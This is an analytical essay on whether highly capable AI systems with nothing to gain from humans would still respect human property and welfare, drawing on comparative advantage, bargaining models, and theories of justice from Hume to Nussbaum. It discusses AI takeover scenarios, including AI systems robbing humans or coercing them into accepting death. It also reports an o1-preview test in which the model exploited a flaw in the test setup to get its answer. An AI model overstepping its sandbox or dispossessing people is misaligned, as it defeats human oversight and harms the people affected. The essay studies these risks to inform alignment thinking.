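Like Salib and Goldstein's version, the argument works only if AI is limited by a shortage of something people don't need, such as computing power. If owners could turn any amount of energy into more AI, they might profit from bidding up the price of energy until people could not afford food. Smith thinks governments would probably prevent this, and that the rising cost of chip factories may limit AI before energy does. In a 2026 repost of the essay, Smith says the main economic danger is that AI will take too much land and energy, and favours laws limiting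 the resources data centres use.

Mohseni replies that people would also have to add more to the AI's output than it costs to keep them at their old standard of living. Yudkowsky (2024) similarly objects in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that the standard examples of comparative advantage assume both sides will continue to exist, and do not show that a worker's output will pay for the worker's food.

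American working horses are a useful test of these arguments. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but their numbers collapsed. Smith explains that their food had become cheaper, but the land under city stables and the human labour of looking after horses were worth more in other uses. In Mohseni's terms, people's independence from horses rose towards 1, and horses had no way to punish people for abandoning them. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before. The remaining horses either provide something a tractor cannot or have owners who are fond of them.

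The horses show that comparative advantage does not guarantee a living, but they are a poor guide to the prospects of people with property. Horses owned nothing, so they had no other means of support once their work was gone. People own land and savings, and some could live on rent or dividends if their wages disappeared. They can also vote and organise. The comparison is much closer for people who have only their wages, particularly where the state provides little support. The number of horses is also an imperfect measure of their welfare, since a riding horse today may live better than a cab horse did.

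### Shared law without shared values

Property would protect people only if AI systems respected it. Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, thinks they might respect it without sharing human values. He compares a future with vastly more capable robots to a foreign country where someone plans to retire. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they care mainly about whether the inhabitants will leave their property alone. If the robots settled their own disputes under the same law that protected humans, people could live comfortably on "retirement income" from what they owned.

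Assadi (2026), in *The case for AI property rights*, explains why AI systems might respect human property rights even after human labour had become worthless. The other forty-nine American states could amend the Constitution and seize Alaska's wealth, about a trillion dollars, and they could easily defeat Alaska in a war. In Assadi's view, they hold back mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards, and the economy would suffer. An AI that joined in robbing humans would likewise have to worry that other AI systems would rob it next.

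This argument answers Mohseni's third premise better than the threat of human retaliation does. Sabotage by people matters less as AI output grows, but a collapse of trust among AI systems could destroy a large fraction of that output however large it grew. If that fraction were larger than *x_h*, even independent AI systems that didn't care about people would have reason to leave them what they need. Mohseni replies that either the law's enforcers would themselves be AI systems, so it would matter whether they cared about humans, or the law would have to be a constraint inside the AI, which is a form of alignment. But on Assadi's account, the enforcers need only care about their own property.

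The harder problem is that robbing one clearly marked group may not frighten anyone else. The history is mixed. Foreigners became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants when the Inquisition was seizing the assets of families of Jewish descent, but Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once he could turn to Italian merchants instead. AI systems might easily distinguish between taking from humans and taking from each other.

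Assadi accepts that the argument fails if one AI outgrows all the others, or if AI systems can coordinate well enough to keep the peace without property rights. Assadi is most troubled by the example of Tasmania, where European colonists took everything from a people with far simpler technology. Assadi expects AI to join human institutions gradually, and in January 2026 put the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 percent. *On Owning Galaxies* is much bleaker, and treats property rights as "entries in government databases" that a superintelligent AI would have no need to respect.

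### Less reason to attack

An AI that needs nothing from people may also have little reason to harm them. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, argues that as a group loses influence, it becomes easier to harm but less worth harming. Hunter-gatherers rarely interfere with other people's plans, so most people have no reason to act against them. If hunter-gatherers controlled the world's major governments, their opponents would have a motive to fight them.

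Wild animals are an obvious counterexample, since people destroy their habitats without bearing them ill will. Barnett expects humans to fare better than animals for three reasons. Humans can negotiate agreements, and they may be able to enhance their own abilities. AI systems might also want a norm that protects less capable agents, because newer systems could one day overtake them.

Steven Byrnes replied to Barnett that selfish agents would follow such a norm only if someone punished those who broke it, and that a broad coalition of AI systems could agree to drop it. He also argued that bargaining would not save people, because the terms would get worse as they had less to offer or threaten. Eventually, AI systems might offer humans only a painless death in return for not resisting. This is an extreme case of a settlement that both sides prefer to war but leaves the weaker side far below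 its no-interaction baseline.

Mohseni agrees with Barnett about an AI that can get everything it wants elsewhere, though the result would be mutual avoidance, which would end once the AI wanted something that people have.

People may also value being able to correct the AI. Suppose that this ability counts for a quarter of their welfare, that they would correct the AI half the time if they had full control, and that the AI has a limited goal it has already fully achieved. In Mohseni's model, an AI with all the bargaining power would then accept full control only if its alignment were at least 0.67, however capable it was. More effective oversight raises this threshold because the AI gives up more by accepting control.

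### Small costs and satiable goals

A powerful AI might give up almost nothing by sparing humanity. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and the AI could still collect all the rest. Yudkowsky compares asking for this light to asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that does not give him a reason to pay.

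Mohseni's formula supports Yudkowsky if the AI values every unit of output equally. The AI then loses whatever output it gives up to spare people, and a larger solar system does not reduce that loss. If the Earth's sunlight would bring the AI 20 more units, it needs an alignment of 0.97 to forgo them, whether it already has 100 units or 44 billion.

The result is very different for an AI that values extra resources less as it gets richer. If it cared only about percentage gains, an alignment of less than one in a billion would be enough for it to leave the Earth its sunlight. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* similarly argues that even a tiny preference would decide the matter when the AI has so little at stake, but adds that the preference could also be for people to die.

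Yudkowsky doubts that developers would settle for an easily satisfied AI. If an OpenAI model escaped to the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would consider it a failure and build another. A lazy AI might also build a more ambitious one to do its work. Yudkowsky's example of ambition is a 2024 security test in which the program that OpenAI's o1-preview was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, used it to start a new copy of the program, and got the answer that way. This shows persistence in an assigned task but is weak evidence of an unlimited desire for resources.

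The argument from competition is stronger because it requires only one successful AI with open-ended goals. Mohseni's result on selection implies that such an AI would outgrow more easily satisfied systems unless something held it back. Satiable goals would therefore protect people only if nearly every powerful AI had them, or if the satisfied majority were willing to restrain the others.

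## What the strong owe to those who cannot resist

Suppose a stronger party needs nothing from a weaker one and has nothing to fear from it. Self-interest then gives the stronger party little reason to restrain itself, but it may still have duties to the weaker one. Philosophers disagree about whether these would be duties of justice, which the weaker party could claim as a right, or only duties of kindness.

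### Hume's species

In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures who live among people but are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never make us "feel the effects of their resentment", whatever we did to them. Hume thought that the "laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they would have no property rights against us.

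Hume argued that justice exists only because it is useful. People respect one another's property because each of them is better off when everyone does. He thought we would gain nothing by extending these rules to creatures that could not stop us from taking what we wanted.

Hume's creatures might still be useful to us. Since they can reason, they could presumably farm or keep accounts, but they could not refuse to do it. Being useful does not protect a party that cannot withhold its work. Even if we treated the creatures gently, as Hume says we should, they would be like slaves with a kind master.

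Hume wrote that Europeans in the Americas were "tempted to imagine" that the native peoples could not resist them, and had thrown off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". Sugden (2019), in *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection*, finds it hard to know how Hume would have shown that the Europeans were unjust as well as inhumane. Perhaps Hume meant that they had the facts wrong, because native peoples could and did resist. But then the injustice depended on how well the victims could fight, and it would have shrunk as European weapons improved.

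### Gauthier's bargain

Justice as mutual advantage is the view that the rules of justice are those that each self-interested party gains by keeping. The philosopher David Gauthier gave a well-known modern version in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He asked what limits on their conduct rational people would accept if they took no interest in one another's welfare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that where agreement is possible and beneficial, people are rationally required both to accept the terms and to keep them.

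Gauthier required bargainers to first give up anything they had gained by making the others worse off. He adapted this rule from John Locke, and it moves the disagreement point towards the no-interaction baseline. Under it, Athens could not have opened its talks with Melos by threatening a siege. But the rule restrains people only towards those they have reason to cooperate with, and Athens wanted nothing that Melos produced.

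Gauthier admitted that his theory excludes animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth, who "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He was not inclined to change the theory for that reason. In a passage quoted in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (Van Schoelandt, 2022), he told readers whose intuitions conflict with the theory to ask how much weight intuitions can have if morality is a matter of rational choice.

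### The vulnerability objection

Many philosophers think this admission refutes the theory. Their argument, known as the vulnerability objection, runs roughly as follows.

1. On the mutual advantage view, the rules of justice are those that self-interested people each gain by keeping.
2. Self-interested people gain by keeping rules only towards those who can benefit or harm them.
3. Some people can do neither.
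4. On this view, therefore, nobody owes those people justice.
5. Any adequate account of justice must protect them.
6. The mutual advantage view is therefore not an adequate account of justice.

Gauthier accepts that his theory excludes the helpless but denies that this counts against it. The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf thinks self-interested people can gain from rules that protect even the helpless. Hume's defenders reply that we can have strict duties to the helpless without calling them duties of justice.

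The objection covers two kinds of weakness, which *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson 2022) distinguishes. Some people cannot add to what others produce, and some cannot inconvenience anyone. For example, two musicians who disturb each other's practice can offer each other silence, even though neither produces anything the other wants. Someone who could not make a noise would have no silence to offer. Hume's creatures can add to what others produce but cannot inconvenience anyone, so people would be tempted to exploit them, whereas people who cannot produce anything are more at risk of neglect.

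### The Provider-Recipient game

Vanderschraaf (2011) argues in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* that the objection relies on a Contribution Requirement, the rule that only those who add to the gains from cooperation may share in them. He thinks the mutual advantage view can do without this rule and uses a game to show how.

Each round of the Provider-Recipient game randomly pairs people and assigns their roles. A provider produces a good and offers some of it to a recipient. An active recipient can accept the offer or destroy the good, which leaves both with nothing. An inactive recipient, like someone who is seriously ill, can do neither, so the provider can safely keep everything. The same person may be a provider in one round and inactive in the next.

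Self-interest can still protect inactive recipients, who cannot reject offers, if everyone follows a shared rule. Anyone who has offered an innocent person less than half is guilty. Providers offer half to the innocent and nothing to the guilty. Active recipients accept any offer from an innocent provider and reject every offer from a guilty one, however generous. Later partners therefore punish anyone who cheats an inactive recipient, so the powerless never have to do it themselves.

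Sharing leaves everyone better off only if half the good is worth more than half as much as the whole. This is often true of necessities, since a second loaf of bread is worth less to a hungry person than the first. Suppose the value of a share is its square root, so half the good is worth about 0.71 times as much as the whole. Suppose also that each person is a provider in half the rounds, and that one recipient in five is inactive. The table gives the average payoff per round.

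| What providers do | Value is the square root of the share | Value is proportional to the share |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep everything** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Share with active recipients only** | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| **Share with everyone** | 0.71 | 0.50 |

In the last column, sharing only moves the same total value around. In the middle column, it works as insurance, because people give up a little when they have plenty and get a lot when they have nothing.

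Vanderschraaf also considered someone unluckier, who meets only inactive recipients when it is her turn to provide. Eriksson reports that she still gains from the rule if she is inactive more than 0.2929 of the time. The square root gives the same figure if she provides in all the other rounds, since she then gives up 0.29 each time she provides and gains 0.71 each time she is inactive.

The punishment also has to outweigh the gain from cheating. In the example, a provider who keeps the whole good from an inactive partner gains 0.29 once. After that she averages only 0.1 a round instead of 0.71, because she gets something only when she is the provider again and her partner is inactive. She does better by sharing if she values the next round at least a third as much as this one.

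Like the merchant guilds, the community has to know who cheated and keep its members from breaking an embargo. When a guilty provider offers half the good, a recipient who refuses gives up something worth 0.71. Recipients will keep refusing only if they expect to lose more by accepting, for example because others would then treat them as guilty too.

### People who will never be providers

The healthy person in this game shares with the sick because she may be sick herself next time. Eriksson objects that this reason no longer holds when people can tell who will always be inactive. Each time a provider shares with such a person, she gives up 0.29 and can expect nothing back. A self-interested community would therefore do best to share with everyone except the permanently inactive. This would protect most children, who will grow up to be providers, and people who are temporarily ill, but not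 people with severe, permanent disabilities.

The rule about guilt does not solve this, because a community still has to choose whom to protect. The folk theorem implies that self-interested people could enforce almost any pattern of behaviour with suitable punishments. They could just as easily make feeding the permanently disabled an offence. Vanderschraaf noticed a related difficulty: once the theory drops the Contribution Requirement, it might require people to extend justice to embryos and some animals. He concluded that the real danger was that the theory would include too many beings.

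Eriksson examines several attempts to show that everyone contributes after all. Society could install ramps or pay for rehabilitation so that more people could work, but self-interested taxpayers would agree only if they gained more than they paid. Some disabled people contribute a great deal in other ways, as Stephen Hawking did in physics, but others cannot. People who need care may give love in return, but feeding them only if they made someone feel loved enough would be a strange kind of justice and would leave them open to abuse. Obeying the law might also count as a contribution, but others would offer little in return for the good behaviour of someone who could do little damage.

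Vanderschraaf could stipulate that people have to contribute only if they can. Eriksson finds this attractive as a moral principle, but thinks it abandons the idea of mutual advantage. Vanderschraaf had criticised Gauthier for a similar move, because Gauthier assumed property rights before the bargaining began.

Another objection is that the game shows only that self-interested people *could* protect the vulnerable. Many people think justice requires protection in every society, including those where a less generous custom has taken hold. Van Schoelandt agrees that the mutual advantage view cannot guarantee protection, and says its defenders must argue that a guarantee is too much to ask of a theory of justice. He thinks it is more useful to ask which conditions make protection likely.

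The game protects people whose roles change often and unpredictably, so its result is not encouraging for relations between very unequal parties. A stronger party that expects to stay stronger permanently is like someone who will always be a provider, and Hume's creatures are like people who will always be inactive.

### Sugden's defence of Hume

Sugden thinks the objection misreads Hume, who used "justice" to mean three sets of rules, about keeping possessions, transferring them by consent and fulfilling promises. People had to invent these rules, so Hume had to explain why anyone feels bound by them. He thought kindness and parental care come from natural sympathy and need no such explanation. A father's duty to look after his children is therefore not a duty of justice, but Hume did not think it any less strict than the duty to repay a debt. He also held that the rich have a moral obligation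 to share some of their surplus with people in need. In eighteenth-century Britain, the law required every parish to support its destitute inhabitants.

Sugden's own model, the Mutual Aid Game, suggests how such duties could become part of a working institution. It is based on the collections British workers took up for sick colleagues before the welfare state. A worker who fails to make a required contribution loses good standing and gets no help when sick until he makes one. The group can decide that members who can never contribute are always in good standing.

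Suppose the scheme has ten members, one of whom falls sick each week. Each contribution costs the giver 1 and is worth 2 to the sick member. The table shows how much an able worker gains from it in an average week.

| Members who can never contribute | Gain if the scheme helps them | Gain if it leaves them out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

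Able workers do better by helping everyone than by having no scheme, as long as no more than four members are unable to help others. Eriksson points out that the able would do even better by leaving those members out. Sugden agrees that the able gain nothing from the vulnerable, and that two self-interested farmers would never agree to help each other if only one of them could help.

Sugden thinks people might include the vulnerable anyway. It is a small step from "everyone who is well should contribute" to "everyone who is well should contribute if they can", and it would be inhumane to turn away a colleague who cannot contribute through no fault of his own. Once people follow the more generous rule, self-interest helps to maintain it, because anyone who refuses to help a disabled colleague loses good standing with all the others. People also come to expect one another to comply, and resent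 those who don't. Sugden doubts it matters whether we call this a rule of justice.

This seems a good account of how equals can come to protect people weaker than themselves. The able workers enforce the rule because they need one another. A group of strong states might protect a weak one in the same way, if each valued the others' goodwill more than the weak state's land. A single dominant party has no peers whose help it might need, so only its own sympathy would hold it to the rule. According to Hume, even humanity did not restrain the Europeans in the Americas.

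### Fear of a stronger stranger

A party that dominates everyone it knows may still meet someone stronger. In the short story *[REPOST] The Demiurge’s Older Brother (2017)*, a superintelligence wakes up in one of two civilisations a thousand light years apart. It cannot tell whether the other civilisation has already produced an older superintelligence that would defeat it. Each possible superintelligence works out what the other would agree to, and they reach a bargain without communicating. Whichever turns out to be stronger will protect the weaker one's values, provided that this is not too inconvenient.

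Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, develops a related idea more cautiously. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more beings whose preferences prevail on the largest scale. They might be distant civilisations, the makers of a simulation we live in, or gods. If they share norms, we may have moral and self-interested reasons to respect those norms and to build superintelligent AI that does the same. He compares us to a new immigrant, who may have a duty to obey even laws that seem mildly harmful.

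Whether such reasons would protect weaker parties depends on several quantities. Suppose an agent loses 1 unit by sparing a weaker party. It sees a 5 percent chance of meeting a stronger agent, in which case being spared would be worth 80 units to it. If sparing the weaker party raises its own chance of being spared by *k*, the expected gain is 0.05 × 80 × *k*, or 4*k*, so mercy is worthwhile if *k* is above 0.25. If the agent loses only a thousandth of a unit by showing mercy, *k* needs to be above only 0.00025. If the agent instead sees only a 1 percent chance of meeting a stronger one, the expected gain can't exceed 0.8, so mercy that means giving up 1 unit isn't worthwhile.

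The argument is therefore most useful to weaker parties that the strong lose little by sparing. It also depends on the agent remaining uncertain about its own situation, and Bostrom recognises that some self-interested reasons for following moral norms may disappear as the agent learns more. This is Eriksson's objection applied to the other end of the scale, since people stop insuring against a role once they know they will never have to play it. An agent that knew it was the strongest would have no reason to reward mercy. If the second strongest knew this, it would have no reason to show mercy, and the same reasoning would apply to each weaker agent in turn.

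*Karma tests in logical counterfactual simulations motivates* suggests a way to stop strong agents from mistreating weak ones. Even the strongest agent might be in a simulation whose makers want to see how it treats the weak, and those makers might worry that they are in a simulation too, so no agent could be sure that nobody stronger was watching. But the argument is incomplete without a reason to think that the watchers would reward kindness. They might equally reward obedience or efficient use of resources.

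Bostrom similarly leaves the content of cosmic norms open. He mentions that they could be settled by giving one vote to each person, one vote to each civilisation, or extra votes to the more powerful. Norms that the powerful wrote might not help anyone weaker. *What can we say about the cosmic host* proposes some norms that cooperative civilisations might favour, including giving some moral weight to every being whose welfare matters. It also points out that a rule is not really a norm if it holds only because a stronger party can impose it while giving up almost nothing.

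The same essay breaks Bostrom's argument into five assumptions. Advanced civilisations must be rational in a recognisable sense, some must be able to coordinate, and those that can must have stable preferences about the universe at large. Some of those preferences must give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, all five would have about a 17 percent chance of being true together. Bargains without communication are especially doubtful between very different minds, because each has to predict how the other reasons. A strong agent may find it much harder to predict something stronger than itself, as this bargain requires, than to predict a weak agent.

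### Duties that do not depend on power

Other philosophers think it is a mistake to base justice on what the strong have to gain. Lister (2010) explains in *Justice and Reciprocity* that Brian Barry rejected justice as mutual advantage mainly because of large differences in power. When one side can dominate the other, the weak may gain by accepting almost any terms short of conquest, so deeply unjust rules would count as just under the theory. John Rawls made a similar complaint about bargaining theories, writing that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice".

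Barry's alternative was justice as impartiality. He took its central test from T. M. Scanlon, who later set out his own view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). For Scanlon, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To apply this test, we compare how serious each party's objections are and ignore what each could do to the other. The Melians could object that a principle allowing their destruction would cost them their lives. This is much more serious than the Athenians' objection that a principle forbidding it would make them look weak to their subjects. Scanlon suggests that we might imagine a trustee who objects on behalf of creatures that cannot object themselves.

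The philosopher Allan Gibbard thought Barry had overlooked a position between self-interest and impartiality. People might return good treatment on principle, even when they could get away with cheating. Barry replied that this is still reciprocity, so it leaves out people who have nothing to give.

Lister thinks reciprocity can survive this criticism if we distinguish people who are unable to contribute from people who are unwilling. He thinks the purpose of fair sharing is to create a relationship in which people recognise each other as equals. Someone who could contribute but refuses fails to treat the others as equals, whereas someone who cannot contribute shows no disrespect, so the others still have to share with them. Other duties do not depend on reciprocity. We must not torture a torturer, and we must save a drowning person when it requires little sacrifice, even if that person would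 not do the same for us.

This view would protect Hume's creatures, who are rational and could presumably recognise us as equals if we let them. Rawls would protect them too, since he held that we owe justice to anyone capable of a sense of justice, whether or not they could retaliate. Both views are less clear about beings that cannot recognise anyone as an equal, such as most animals and some people with severe mental impairments. Rawls said that a capacity for a sense of justice was enough to give someone a claim to justice, but he did not say it was necessary.

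Martha Nussbaum criticised Rawls for giving such capacities so large a role. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), she argued that justice means securing for each person a basic level of certain capabilities, such as bodily health, friendship, play and some control over one's surroundings. She based this claim on people's dignity, however little they can give in return, and extended a version of it to animals. On her view, the strong owe the weak much more than gentle usage, because a well-fed creature that cannot make any choices would still lack what it is due. The strong might therefore have to give up a great deal if there were many weak parties to provide for.

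### What would move the powerful

An argument that Athens was acting unjustly would not have saved Melos. Gauthier's theory has an advantage here, since it requires people to do only what already benefits them. Under the other theories, people need some further motive to comply.

Barry and Scanlon appeal to the desire to be able to justify oneself to others. Many people have this desire, but they may feel it only towards those whose opinion matters to them. A colonist who can justify himself to other colonists may never ask what he could say to the people whose land he took. Nussbaum relies on compassion, and hopes that education and good institutions can extend it. People can feel compassion for those who have no power, but it is usually stronger towards those who are nearby or resemble them.

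Rawls relied on a sense of justice, but thought that even people who have one will comply only if they expect others to. This matters most when there are several strong parties. Suppose two powers border a weak country, and each must decide whether to seize its land. If one holds back while its rival takes everything, it will face a stronger rival. The table gives one power's payoffs, first without a moral motive and then with one that subtracts 11 from its payoff whenever it takes part in a seizure.

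| | Rival seizes the land | Rival leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Seize, no moral motive** | 5 | 10 |
| **Seize, moral cost of 11** | −6 | −1 |
| **Leave it alone** | −8 | 0 |

Without a moral motive, each power does better by seizing the land whatever its rival does. With a moral cost of 11, each prefers to leave the land alone if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will too. This is an assurance game, and a treaty or inspections could give them the confidence they need. Lister makes the same point about citizens who want to share fairly and need the law mainly to reassure them about one another. A moral cost of 9 would not have changed either power's choice, while one above 13 would make each leave the land alone even if its rival seized it.

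A single dominant party would not need this reassurance. Even a fairly weak moral motive could be enough for it to treat weaker parties well if they had little that it wanted. But that motive might not last, as with the kindly master.

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is some of the best evidence that moral motives can outweigh self-interest. Britain banned its own merchants from the trade in 1807 and then spent decades trying to stop other countries' merchants. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) that the effort cost nearly 2 percent of national income a year for about sixty years. They attributed its persistence largely to religious reformers whose support British governments needed. These reformers could put pressure on Parliament, which most of the people the campaign protected could not do themselves.

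The campaign also continued as Britain grew more powerful, as Rawls's account of moral support would lead us to expect. But in the same decades British colonists were taking Tasmania from its people. Some officials in London and in the colony objected, but the Tasmanians had no comparably influential allies in Parliament, and many colonists wanted their land.
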